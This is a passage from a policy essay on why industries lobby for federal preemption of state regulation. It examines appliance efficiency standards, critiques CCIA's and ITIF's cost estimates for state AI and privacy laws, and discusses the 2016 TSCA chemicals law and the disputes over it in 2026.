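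A state can request a waiver from this ceiling, but it must show that it has "unusual and compelling" energy or water interests that differ substantially from the country's, and that the costs and benefits make its rule preferable to other approaches. Klass reports that as of 2010 the department had never granted a waiver and that only California had asked for one. The department turned down California's request on clothes washers in 2006, and an appeals court sent that decision back for reconsideration in 2009. The EPA had by then granted all 54 of California's requests on vehicles in full or in part.

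Congress added more standards in 1992, 2005 and 2007. The 2005 and 2007 laws included more than 20 between them and often turned existing state standards into federal ones. States could still write those standards because the 1987 ceiling applies only to products that already have a federal standard. Ten states had set standards for a total of 36 types of appliance.

Products under the ceiling did less well. By 2007 the department had missed all 34 of its statutory deadlines for setting standards. It had issued standards for 11 products late and none for the other 23, 12 of which were more than ten years overdue. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated the delays would cost at least $28 billion in lost energy savings by 2030. The department blamed overly ambitious schedules, while others blamed limited resources and slow legal review. Fourteen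 states, along with other organizations, sued in 2005, and in 2006 the department agreed to deadlines for 22 standards.

The second Trump administration wants to undo much of this. The Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026) announced a proposed rule on home appliances and other equipment. In July, *DOE proposes updates to process rule for energy efficiency standards* (Tamborrino, 2026) reported that the proposal would revive a procedural rule from the first Trump administration that the Biden administration had reversed. A consumer advocate quoted in Walton's *DOE wants to 'permanently end' appliance efficiency requirements* (2026) called the proposal an "obstacle course of restrictions." In August, a three-judge panel separately ordered the department to reconsider its 2024 standards for ovens, stoves and cooktops (Farah,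 *Court nixes Biden-era efficiency rule for cooking appliances*, 2026).

Manufacturers said the proposed changes to the Department of Energy's appliance program would make the process more predictable, but they opposed applying them to standards the department had already finalized (Walton, 2026, *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes*). This is likely because many had already redesigned products to comply, and reopening those standards would help competitors that had not. If so, a firm that fought a standard can come to defend it once it has paid for the change, which would help rules that industry requested stay in place.

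None of this would return power to the states. The statute itself bars them from regulating products that already have a federal standard, even if the department works more slowly.

### How credible the state threat must be

The water heater company pays for the patchwork only if the states pass their laws. Suppose it thinks there is a one in four chance that they will, and that otherwise the old 10% rule will continue. Its expected cost without a federal law is then 0.75 × $10 million + 0.25 × $28 million, or $14.5 million. It will no longer support a ceiling above 14.5%, and if it thinks the states are bluffing, it won't support any new ceiling.

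Firms that want preemption may also exaggerate the threat when they talk to Congress. Courts do something similar when they block one state's law for fear that others will copy it. Decker observes in the University of Chicago Law Review that scholars repeat this fear in many fields without analyzing whether it is legitimate. Carmakers warned in the 1960s of 50 different vehicle standards, but only California had adopted limits by March 1966.

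Expecting more state laws can be enough to make firms accept a federal one, though. Under a law like the one for cars, with a 24% federal standard and some states keeping 40%, the water heater company would pay $32 million, more than the three-version patchwork costs. Carmakers would prefer this only if they expected many more than three versions. They may instead have wanted a full federal ceiling and failed to get rid of California's exemption. These sources fit both explanations.

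State action can also bring industry to Congress without producing a law. In 2007, when many states had acted on climate and industry was asking for uniform federal rules, DeShazo and Freeman expected climate legislation soon, with a cap-and-trade system in which companies buy and sell a limited number of permits to pollute. The House passed a cap-and-trade bill in June 2009, but it never became law. Buzbee wrote that year that the bill had already moved from auctioning the permits towards giving them away to powerful interests, and that critics thought its limit on emissions was too high. Industry came to support federal regulation in all four of Vogel's cases, so although they are good evidence of how the bargain works, they are poor evidence of how often state action leads to it.

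### What happens to state experiments under a ceiling

Even a ceiling that is stricter than the old federal rule can become outdated. If a 60% saving became cheap ten years after Congress set the 24% ceiling, no state could require it.

Vogel argues that rules are more likely to get stronger when both the states and the federal government can write innovative ones, an arrangement scholars call dynamic federalism. Cars and appliances are a reasonable test of this claim. Klass points out that California had regulated both before Congress did. Congress then left the state a usable waiver for cars but an almost unusable one for appliances.

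The comparison mostly supports Vogel. National greenhouse gas standards for cars followed California's in 2009, while the Department of Energy was missing every deadline for appliances. Appliances that had no federal standard are even better evidence, because states could still regulate them and Congress repeatedly copied what the states did. That comparison stays within one industry and one federal program. It is imperfect because Congress wrote many of those newer standards itself instead of waiting for the department, and previously unregulated products may be easier to improve. Carlson (2008), who called the appliance system "a mess," proposed reorganizing it to resemble the one for cars.

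But the answer only works while state and federal regulation overlap, and firms in Vogel's account are bargaining to end that overlap. Appliance manufacturers largely succeeded in 1987. The overlap in car regulation survived for half a century, but it depends on an exemption that Congress can narrow and each new administration can interpret differently. The federal appliance standards were late and often out of date, but they applied in every state, including those that would never have written their own.

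Klass suggests ways to keep some of the pressure without 50 sets of rules, such as letting several states adopt a common stricter standard or using sunset provisions more widely. Either would leave manufacturers with less certainty than they obtained in 1987, so we should expect them to resist.

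## The view that one national rulebook is worth having in itself

The water heater company paid $28 million a year under the patchwork of state rules, and $8 million of that went to extra versions and saved no energy. A company could want a national standard just to stop spending that money, without hoping to ruin a competitor or escape a strict state's rules.

Firms that ask for a national rulebook usually say they want one because a single set of rules is valuable in itself, and some economists agree. They argue that one standard ends duplicate compliance, that settled law encourages investment, and that a rule binding every firm lets a careful one spend on safety without falling behind its competitors. If they are right, firms should often support a national rule even when it is strict.

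### Duplicate compliance

Manne, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, told the Justice Department that the best legal system minimizes transaction costs, the costs of doing business beyond the price of the goods. They argue that conflicting state rules raise these costs and keep firms from reaching an efficient scale. Castro, Dascoli and Diebold (2022) write in *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* that even similar laws cost money, because lawyers and engineers have to check every small difference in definitions and scope.

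Many of these costs do not grow with sales, so they burden small companies most. Crenshaw, of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, reports that 65% of small businesses worry about the costs of conflicting state and local AI laws, though this figure does not measure the costs themselves.

Lobbying by large firms against a patchwork of state laws fits poorly with the idea that they use regulation to raise their rivals' costs. A patchwork imposes the kind of fixed cost that drives out small competitors, so a large firm with that aim should have no reason to oppose it. Yet CCIA, which according to CFO Dive lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, campaigns against it. Those companies probably want to save on compliance, although they may also be the main targets of the state laws.

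### Certainty and investment

Suppose a company can build a production line for $40 million and earn $70 million from it. Regulators are choosing between two incompatible safety designs, and converting a finished line from one to the other would cost $35 million. If the company knows the rule before it builds, it makes $30 million whichever design they choose. If it guesses, with even odds of being right, it either makes $30 million or loses $5 million, for an average profit of $12.5 million. Waiting a year for the decision costs $10 million in lost sales and leaves a profit of $20 million, so the company waits. It would gain from a rule settled today even if complying with that rule cost almost $10 million more than either design.

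The case for one national rulebook is a sound argument for settled law, but preemption does not always settle the law. In January 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked Congress to override state AI laws with a temporary federal framework while Congress worked on a lasting one. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) gives "regulatory clarity and consistency" as the aim. But a company cannot plan a ten-year investment around a temporary framework when nobody knows what will replace it.

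Federal policy also changes, and each change affects every state at once. Car emission rules and the procedures for appliance standards have both moved back and forth with the party in the White House. A company might find it easier to plan under ten settled state laws than under a single federal agency that reverses itself every four or eight years.

### The competitive race

The argument about safety spending is easiest to see with two firms that sell the same product and each earn $10 million a year. Thorough safety testing costs a firm $3 million. A firm that skips testing launches sooner and takes $3 million of business from a competitor that tests. But each firm that skips testing causes accidents that scare customers away from the product, which costs both firms $4 million.

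| | B tests | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A $7m, B $7m | A $0, B $9m |
| A skips testing | A $9m, B $0 | A $2m, B $2m |

Whatever B does, A earns $2 million more by skipping the tests, and B is in the same position. Both skip them and earn $2 million each, though they would earn $7 million each if both tested. Both would support a law that made them test, even though neither would test alone.

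The law works only if someone enforces it. A firm gains $2 million by skipping the tests, so to deter it, the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught must exceed $2 million. With a $5 million fine, inspectors must catch more than two violators in five. A firm that wants the rule for this reason should want strong enforcement, including against itself.

The argument also depends on accidents hurting both firms. If a firm's accidents cost it $8 million and cost its competitor nothing, testing is the better choice whatever the competitor does, and neither firm needs a law. The argument is strongest for industries in which customers cannot tell a careful producer from a careless one.

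The argument that two rival firms need regulation to stop a race between them supports a federal floor better than a federal ceiling. Stopping the race requires a minimum that binds both firms. If California then requires more testing from anyone who sells there, both firms pay for it and neither gains an advantage, unless one of them does not sell in California. A firm that cites the race and also insists on preempting state rules needs another reason for preemption, such as avoiding duplicate compliance work.

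### Railroads and meat packers

People who believe that firms get the rules they want often cite the historian Gabriel Kolko. In *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) and *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), he argued that big business sought much of the federal regulation of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Railroads had tried to keep rates up by private agreement, but they kept secretly cutting prices. Many railroad executives came to favor federal control, and they backed a 1903 law against secret rebates to large shippers. They also wanted protection from state legislatures that were setting their own rates.

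European governments banned American pork in the 1880s for fear of disease, and the large meat packers wanted a federal inspection stamp that foreign buyers would trust. When Congress tightened inspection in 1906, the large packers supported the principle but fought over who would pay, and Congress charged the cost to taxpayers.

After rereading Kolko, the economist Bryan Caplan concluded in Bet On It's *The Other Reason Big Business Supports Federal Regulation* that the businesses that favored regulation mainly wanted standardization. On this reading, firms choose federal regulation as "the lesser evil, rather than a positive good," because otherwise they must deal with 50 states and thousands of local governments.

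Kolko's own account gives this view some support, since he described business as seeking stability, predictability and security from the federal government. The packers fit the race-to-the-bottom argument well, because one company shipping diseased pork could close a foreign market to all of them. The railroads fit it less well, since a law against rebates helped them stop undercutting one another, which is what Stigler would expect a cartel to want.

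Caplan cites no particular passages from Kolko, and his modern example also fails to separate the wish for uniform rules from the wish for weaker ones. In 2006 a federal judge blocked a Maryland law that required very large employers, in practice Wal-Mart, to spend a minimum share of payroll on health care. The judge held that the law conflicted with ERISA, the 1974 federal law on employee benefits, which lets companies run one benefit plan nationwide. ERISA set no such minimum, so Wal-Mart got a rule that was both uniform and weaker.

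### What the patchwork costs

To measure the cost of a patchwork of differing laws, economists would compare it with one law of the same strictness. The two best-known cost estimates in the debates over AI and privacy come from other comparisons.

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that the federal government would gain about $600 billion through 2035 from preempting state AI laws. Cheaper contracts account for $39 billion of this. CCIA expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. It multiplies this by the 20% increase in contractors' use of AI that it assumes preemption would cause, and by a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI.

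The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA used the official GDP forecast for the case without preemption and assumed that GDP would be 1.5% higher by 2035 with preemption. It also assumed the government would collect 17.3% of the difference, the historical average. In 2035, for example, GDP would be $659 billion higher and the government would collect $114 billion of the increase.

The total depends largely on the 1.5% figure, which comes from *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The forecast compares an economy that uses AI with one that does not, and it does not consider state laws. By crediting the whole gain to preemption, CCIA in effect assumes that state laws would eliminate every economic benefit of AI, though it claims only that adoption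 "would likely slow significantly." The 131 state laws that CCIA counted do not enter its tax calculation, so the result would be the same however many laws the states had passed.

Arnon's formula makes the productivity gain proportional to the rate at which firms adopt AI. Under the more modest assumption that preemption would increase adoption by a fifth across the economy, it would account for a sixth of the total gain, or about $94 billion instead of $561 billion. Nobody has tested the one-fifth figure, and it could easily be far too high.

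CCIA's total also depends heavily on the forecast used. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the gain at up to $269 billion, including $204 billion in taxes. That version used a forecast that AI would add 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, but counted it as a flat $120 billion every year. If each year's extra growth had built on the last, the same method would have given about $1.1 trillion in taxes.

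Other researchers are less confident that AI will bring in so much revenue. Arnon's very preliminary estimate is that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion from 2026 to 2035, which is less than CCIA expects from preemption alone. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) describes work by Yale's Budget Lab in which a slow AI boost barely changes federal revenue in 2030, while rapid growth adds $216 billion that year. CCIA's estimate for 2030 is $47 billion. AI has advanced quickly since Arnon's forecast, so the gains may well be larger. Larger gains would raise the amount at stake, but we still wouldn't know what share of it state laws put at risk.

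The estimate for privacy laws at least uses data on state laws. Castro and his co-authors work at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors preemption. They counted 15 kinds of privacy restriction that states passed between 2003 and 2021 and found that each additional restriction was associated with a 0.39% fall in industry profits. They then estimated that if all 50 states passed privacy laws over 15 years, businesses outside the state that passed each law would bear costs of $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over a decade.

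The total depends mainly on how Castro and colleagues treat other states' laws. A business in Ohio gets a score for Ohio's restrictions, plus a score for every other state's, weighted by that state's share of consumer industries. If California and Ohio had the same restriction, the formula would count it twice. The model therefore assigns the same cost to fifty identical laws as to fifty conflicting laws with the same number of restrictions, although a company could comply with fifty identical laws nearly as cheaply as with one. The model also controls for each state's GDP but not for other lasting differences between states, so some of the 0.39% may reflect something else about California.

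The headline of ITIF's *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022) goes further by comparing the patchwork with a single federal law, but Castro and colleagues never subtracted the cost of such a law. ITIF (2019) had estimated that a federal law as demanding as California's or Europe's would cost about $122 billion a year. Subtracting that from the $239 billion total for 50 state laws leaves $117 billion. The headline could therefore be roughly right for a strict federal law, if the two methods were comparable and the double counting were not a problem. A weaker federal law would save more, but the extra savings would come from its weaker requirements rather than its uniformity.

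Events have also differed from the scenario, which had 32 states with privacy laws by its fifth year. In *The State of Privacy*, also from ITIF, Johnson (2026) counts 21 broad state privacy laws as of June 2026. Johnson still wants Congress to preempt them, but found more agreement than disagreement among them. They differed mainly on whether consumers can opt out of all data sharing at once and whether companies are guaranteed a chance to fix a violation before paying a penalty. Crenshaw (2026) likewise observes that most states follow the model pioneered by Virginia, a state that Castro and colleagues had put in their strictest category. Crenshaw objects to the stricter laws of "outlier" states such as California and Maryland.

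### Objections

Firms often build to the strictest state's rule and sell the result everywhere. Manne and colleagues acknowledge this and call it the California Effect. They count 17 states and the District of Columbia that have adopted California's vehicle standards, making up more than 40% of the car market. They complain that the result is a national standard that Congress never debated. That may be a fair complaint about democracy, since people in Texas do not vote in California. But a company that sells one product nationwide does not pay for duplicate versions. Preemption would instead save it the cost of meeting the strict rule.

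When state rules differ, a company can make separate versions of its product or build every unit to the strictest standard, and it will pick the cheaper option. The water heater company made separate versions because building everything to the strictest standard would have cost it $12 million more. Building to the strictest standard fails when state rules conflict so that no single product satisfies them all. CCIA predicts that each new AI law could conflict with at least one other, but names no two existing laws that do.

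Another objection is that states often act because the federal government has not. Glicksman and Levy (2007) observe that frustration with federal inaction or weak federal rules increasingly leads states to pass stricter environmental laws. If those laws fill a gap, part of the cost of complying with them is the cost of solving a problem, and estimates that leave out the benefits, as CCIA's and ITIF's do, will overstate what preemption saves.

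The law professor Roderick Hills argued in *Against Preemption* (2007) that state laws also improve what Congress does, because they push industries to demand a national answer to problems that Congress would otherwise neglect. He concluded that courts should be slow to find preemption, so that firms have to ask Congress for it openly and argue with their opponents over the national rule.

In *Preemption Hard Look Review, Regulatory Interaction, and the Quest for Stewardship*, Buzbee objects that claims about the cost of overlapping regulation are factual, and that agencies should have to prove them to courts that examine the evidence closely before they override state law. Buzbee (2009) also points out that overlap is normal in American law, since firms regulated under a federal floor often answer to several lawmakers at once. He goes too far in calling industry requests for preemption antiregulatory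 by nature, since the appliance manufacturers accepted mandatory standards in exchange for preemption.

Pat Garofalo, who writes Boondoggle, a newsletter on corporations and state policy, doubts that firms value uniformity much at all. His article *Beware Corporations Whining About a 'Patchwork of State Laws'* gives the example of non-compete agreements, which stop workers from joining a competitor. State laws on these agreements differ, and a national rule would have ended their enforcement for all but the richest executives. Companies and trade groups sued to block the rule, and so kept the patchwork. Garofalo adds that many companies incorporate in Delaware because its law differs from other states'.

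The non-compete case shows that those firms valued lenient rules more than uniform ones, but they may still have valued uniformity. Similarly, the water heater company would save $8 million if Congress replaced the patchwork with a uniform 20% standard, even though it would fight a uniform 40% standard. But a national standard can be strong or weak, so a firm that claims to want uniformity for its own sake should be able to name a strong national rule it would accept.

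### What the three views predict

The three views overlap, and one company may have all three motives, but they lead us to expect different things, especially when a bill combines strict duties with uniform rules or when the threat of state regulation fades. Support for regulation in general is weak evidence for any of them, because a firm gives up nothing by voicing it. Support for a specific bill is better evidence, as is opposition to a bill that leaves out the part a firm really wanted.

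| | Firms obtain the rules they want | State laws push firms into accepting stronger federal ones | One national rulebook is worth having in itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Strict where the costs fall on smaller competitors, weak where they fall on the largest firms | Stricter than earlier federal law, weaker than the strictest state | Strict or lenient, so long as the savings from uniformity exceed the extra cost |
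| Uniformity | Only where it protects the firms that asked | A federal ceiling, with exceptions where states have bargaining power | The same rules everywhere, with few exceptions |
| Durability | Long, because the firms that gain defend the rule | Firms seek a weaker rule once the threat from the states fades | Long, because firms resist changes in either direction |
| Specific bills or regulation in general | Specific bills that the largest firms helped to shape | Regulation in general while states only threaten, then specific bills with preemption once state laws pass | Specific bills that make the rules uniform, including some strict ones |

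## Chemicals: the 2016 law that manufacturers supported and now want changed

Chemical manufacturers backed a specific bill, Congress passed it, and the law has now been in force for ten years. None of the other four industries asked for a law that has been in force as long.

### Why the 1976 law restricted so few chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 covers industrial and commercial chemicals, while other laws cover pesticides, drugs and food additives. It let about 62,000 chemicals already on the market stay there without a review. To restrict one of them, the EPA had to find that it posed an unreasonable risk, taking the cost of a restriction into account, and then choose the least burdensome rule that would protect people adequately. Before it could make a company test a chemical, the agency usually had to show that the chemical might be dangerous, which was hard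 to do without the tests.

In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most products containing asbestos. Two years later a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, threw out most of the ban, largely because the EPA had not shown that milder measures would fail. The agency did not use the same power to ban another existing chemical before 2016. Over four decades it restricted five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals, and Congress had ordered the restrictions on one of them, the insulating fluids called PCBs.

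Until 2016, a company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before making it, and could go ahead if the agency did nothing. Michal Freedhoff, who helped negotiate the 2016 law as a Senate aide and ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, said in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft* (2026) that between 1976 and 2016, 80% of new chemicals went on sale without a formal safety review. She said the EPA was sometimes reasonably confident that they were safe and sometimes ran out of time.

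### State bans and demands from retailers

States began to restrict chemicals that the EPA had left alone. California banned two flame retardants in 2003, Washington limited lead, cadmium and phthalates in children's products in 2008, and Minnesota banned bisphenol A from baby bottles in 2009. Retailers also made demands, and in 2013 Walmart told suppliers to phase out about ten chemicals in household and personal care products.

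The 1976 law gave manufacturers little protection from any of this. Its preemption section (OpenJurist, *15 USC 2617*) left states free to regulate a chemical until the EPA acted on it. Even after the EPA restricted a chemical, a state could ban its use. Manufacturers also could not reassure nervous retailers by pointing to a federal finding of safety, because the EPA had seldom made one.

The American Chemistry Council published its principles for a new law in 2009. Senator Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, was pushing bills that the industry opposed. His 2011 version would have made manufacturers show a reasonable certainty of no harm and left states free to be stricter. It cleared a committee on a party-line vote in 2012 but never reached the Senate floor. In 2013 Lautenberg joined the Republican David Vitter on a new bill with stronger preemption of state rules, and the Council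 endorsed it. Lautenberg died weeks later, and Congress named the final law after him.

According to the Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026), businesses wanted a "predictable, reliable, and credible" federal system, advocacy groups wanted transparency, and unions wanted safer workplaces. Republican senator Jim Inhofe counted more than 150 outside groups that supported the bill, including manufacturers, the oil and gas industry and environmentalists, according to Manufacturing Dive. The House passed the final bill 403 to 12 in 2016, and the Senate passed it by voice vote.

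### What the law exchanged

Manufacturers accepted a tougher safety standard. The EPA now does not consider cost when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, and it must consider vulnerable groups such as infants and workers. It weighs cost only when choosing among restrictions that would remove the risk. Congress also dropped the least-burdensome test, under which the asbestos ban had failed.

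The law made reviews mandatory. The EPA had to start promptly on ten existing chemicals and have at least 20 high-priority ones under evaluation by the end of 2019. Each evaluation must take no more than three years, or three and a half with an extension. If the agency finds an unreasonable risk, it has two years to issue a rule and can extend that by up to two more. A company can no longer start producing a new chemical just because the EPA has not objected; the agency must first make a finding. The EPA can also order tests without first showing that a chemical is risky.

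Manufacturers also agreed to help fund the program. The law lets the EPA collect fees of up to 25% of the program's annual costs or $25 million, whichever is lower. In return, manufacturers got new limits on states' power to regulate chemicals.

### When a state may no longer act

The law's preemption clause applies to one chemical at a time. Suppose the EPA designates a degreasing solvent as high priority. States may restrict it until the agency publishes the scope of its evaluation, which lists the hazards and uses it will examine. After that, they may not adopt new restrictions on those hazards and uses, although they can keep enforcing old ones. This pause ends when the EPA publishes its evaluation or misses the deadline for it. The agency has six months to set the scope, so the pause lasts roughly two and a half to three years.

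If the EPA then concludes that the solvent poses no unreasonable risk, states can no longer restrict the uses the agency examined. If it finds such a risk, it writes a rule, and states can restrict those uses again until the rule takes effect.

| Stage | New state restriction | State restriction adopted since April 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the EPA sets the scope | Allowed | Stays |
| During the evaluation, up to its deadline | Blocked | Stays |
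| Risk found, federal rule not yet in effect | Allowed | Stays |
| Federal finding of no unreasonable risk | Blocked | Falls |
| Federal rule in effect | Blocked unless identical | Falls unless identical |

The pause never applied to the first ten chemicals, because the EPA chose them through a separate process. Throughout, states can still require companies to report information that the EPA does not ask for, and they can regulate under their own water, air and waste laws as long as their rules do not contradict the federal decision. They can also copy a federal rule and enforce it themselves, with penalties no harsher than the federal ones. The law preserves private lawsuits over injuries.

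The law protects older state rules through two cutoff dates. States may keep enforcing any restriction on a specific chemical that they imposed before April 22, 2016, and they may still take action under any law that was in effect on August 31, 2003. The 2003 date was already in the Senate bill when the Environmental Defense Fund (2015) explained that it protects California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about certain chemicals. The cutoff for restrictions on specific chemicals moved during the bargaining. It was January 1, 2015, in that Senate bill and August 1, 2015, in the versions that the Congressional Research Service later compared. The final date gave states almost 16 more months of protected rules than the Senate bill would have.

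Once a federal decision is final, the EPA may grant a state a waiver if compelling conditions justify it, the state rule would not unduly burden interstate commerce, and the science is sound. During the pause, the EPA must grant a waiver if the state's concern rests on peer-reviewed science and its rule would not unduly burden interstate commerce or violate federal law. It must also grant one to a state that passed or proposed its restriction early enough in the process. If the agency misses its 110-day deadline on a request made during the pause, the waiver takes effect automatically. On paper, states have an easier path during the pause than they have ever had under the appliance law.

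### What the EPA has done with its new powers

The EPA finished its first ten evaluations between June 2020 and January 2021. It was much slower with the next 20, which were due by mid-2023 even with extensions. Two of them, on the solvents trans-1,2-dichloroethylene and 1,2-dichloropropane, were still drafts in October 2026 (Bergeson 2026, *EPA Releases Draft Risk Evaluations for trans-1,2-Dichloroethylene and 1,2-Dichloropropane*). The delay helped states in one respect, because the pause on new state restrictions ended when the deadline passed.

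In 2024 the EPA issued rules on five of the first ten chemicals: chrysotile asbestos, methylene chloride, trichloroethylene, perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride. That was as many existing chemicals as it had restricted in the previous 40 years. The asbestos ban came 33 years after the Fifth Circuit struck down most of an earlier ban. In 2021 the agency had also restricted five chemicals that persist in the environment, under a faster procedure that Congress had ordered. Freedhoff told senators in March 2026 that the EPA had not proposed or finalized any rules on existing chemicals in the previous year.

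The courts have since undone part of it. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the EPA found in 2020 that 47 of 53 uses of methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers and degreasers, posed an unreasonable risk to health. Environmental groups and a union sued for a broader evaluation, and the agency responded in 2022 by finding that the chemical as a whole posed an unreasonable risk (NRDC, *Neighbors for Environmental Justice, et al. v. EPA, et al. (Methylene Chloride)*). Its 2024 rule banned 40 of the 53 uses. For the other 13, it limited workers' exposure to 2 parts per million over eight hours, compared with the 25 that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) allows.

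The American Chemistry Council told the Fifth Circuit that the EPA had overstepped with its methylene chloride rule, while the Sierra Club argued that the rule had not gone far enough (Lotshaw, *Trade Group, Enviros Clash Over EPA Methylene Chloride Rule*, 2024). New York and other states filed a brief defending the rule. In May 2025 the EPA dropped two of its legal positions (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent*, 2025).

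On September 15, 2026, the court struck down the whole rule. According to Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, the court held that the EPA had to judge each use separately instead of the chemical as a whole, and could restrict a use only as far as necessary to remove an unreasonable risk. The court also found that the EPA lacked adequate evidence for assuming that workers go without protective equipment. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, expects the ruling to affect later rules, because it holds the EPA to a stricter standard of evidence than most agencies face. Under the preemption clause, the ruling presumably also gives states back their power over uses that the rule had covered, so manufacturers that escaped the federal limits could face state ones.

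Other cases are unfinished or had the opposite result. Bloomberg Law's *Court Stays Perchloroethylene Case So EPA Can Revise Rule* (2025) reported that the Fifth Circuit paused a challenge to the perchloroethylene rule in December 2025 so that the EPA could rewrite parts of it, including a workplace limit of 0.14 parts per million. The agency planned to finish the new version in 2027. Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend* reported that in May 2026 the Ninth Circuit found that the EPA's rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant, had not properly addressed exposure through waste, recycling and sewage sludge. The court sent the rule back to the EPA but left it in force.

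Most of the industry's frustration is with the review of new chemicals. The American Chemistry Council counted more than 444 chemicals waiting in 2026. About 92% were past the 90-day deadline, and more than 300 had been pending for over a year.

### The industry's complaint and the reply to it

Manufacturers object to the outcome of the reviews as well as the wait. Richard Engler, a former EPA chemist who testified at the March 2026 Senate hearing for a coalition of chemical companies, said the EPA puts restrictions on 85 to 90% of new chemicals. Unless a chemical is low in hazard, the agency restricts it even when people are unlikely to be exposed to it. Some companies have given up on the American market and register their products in Europe, Canada or Asia instead. Engler blamed vague terms in the statute, such as "may present an unreasonable risk," and said four administrations in a row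 had read them too strictly.

The Semiconductor Industry Association has a narrower request, that reviews take into account the small quantities of chemicals and the sealed equipment used in chip factories. Kevin Cramer, the Republican who chaired the hearing, said a new chipmaking chemical can need up to 15 years of testing before it reaches the American market, while Europe and Asia approve such chemicals in under three months.

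Freedhoff did not deny the delays, but said the EPA has never had enough money or staff to meet its deadlines. About a quarter of the agency's staff left in the year before the hearing, and the chemicals office had lost about 40 of roughly 360 people. She said that under Biden the EPA cut review times for semiconductor chemicals to about a third of those for others by prioritizing them and standardizing the science. If so, the agency can speed up reviews without a change in the law, at least for the chemicals it prioritizes. Some environmental groups add that ten years is too early to rewrite a law whose meaning the courts have only begun to settle.

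Engler agreed that the EPA needs more resources and said that his coalition did not want "bad decisions faster." The two sides disagree more sharply over how sure the EPA must be before it restricts a new chemical. The Senate draft would require it to find that a chemical is more likely than not to pose an unreasonable risk. Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, objected that the EPA could not restrict a chemical with a 45% chance of causing cancer in pregnant women. Engler replied that the EPA currently demands about 99% confidence that a chemical is safe.

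Both thresholds are flawed because they ignore the size of the harm. Suppose protective equipment would cost users of a new chemical $2 million, and without it the chemical has a 10% chance of doing $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, so the equipment is worth buying, but a more-likely-than-not test would not let the EPA require it. If the possible damage were only $5 million, the expected damage would be $500,000, less than the equipment costs, but the EPA's current approach might still require it. Engler's complaint is strongest for everyday hazards such as skin irritation, and Padilla's for cancer.

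Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, pointed out that the EPA would have to meet the draft's standard early in a review, before it had gathered much data. That makes the standard even riskier, since a dangerous chemical could pass for lack of testing.

### The two drafts and the fees

The EPA's authority to collect fees was due to expire on September 30, 2026, which gave manufacturers an opportunity to ask for other changes to the law. House Republicans released a broad draft in January, and the Senate environment committee released a narrower one in February. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), a comparison from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the two drafts as very different.

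The House draft would revise how the EPA orders tests, reviews new chemicals and manages existing ones. It would also change the rules for citizens' petitions and the law's relationship to other federal laws. The Senate draft would mostly change reviews of new chemicals. Besides the new standard, it would create faster tracks for familiar chemicals and for small quantities in controlled settings, and let accredited outside assessors review companies' risk assessments.

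The Senate draft would also exempt some chemicals from review because they are equivalent to ones already on the EPA's inventory. The Environmental Law Institute's article calls a version of this idea "particularly elegant," since the same substance made from a different raw material would not need a second review. Freedhoff objected that most chemicals on the inventory have never been reviewed. Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, gave the example of oils made from melted plastic, which could skip review because they resemble naphtha, although they may contain additives that naphtha does not.

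A third proposal, Senator Pete Ricketts's Sound Science Act, deals with existing chemicals and would forbid the EPA to assume that employers break other federal laws, including OSHA's worker safety rules. The Fifth Circuit later gave the industry much of the same protection when it rejected the EPA's assumption about protective equipment.

Neither draft has become law. On September 2, 2026, President Trump signed a stopgap spending act that extended the fee authority to December 11, and Congress put off the amendments as the midterm elections approached (Bergeson 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). Democrats then won both chambers. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but probably would not make larger changes. Whitehouse had already offered to support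 a simple renewal.

### Strength, uniformity and durability

The 2016 law is clearly stronger than the 1976 one. The EPA must now review new chemicals before production starts, and the law removed the cost test that had blocked the agency from restricting existing ones. One of the five rules from 2024 is no longer in force and the EPA is rewriting another, but the remaining three still compare well with the five issued in 40 years under the 1976 law. Residents of most states also gained, since few states had many chemical rules of their own.

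The law is weaker than the bill Lautenberg had proposed without industry support. But that bill never won a Republican vote in committee and would have needed several on the Senate floor, so holding out for it would probably have left the 1976 law in place. The law could also weaken protection in the strictest states, such as California, because they cannot add restrictions to a use once the EPA has ruled on it. But the EPA has ruled on so few chemicals that California has lost little.

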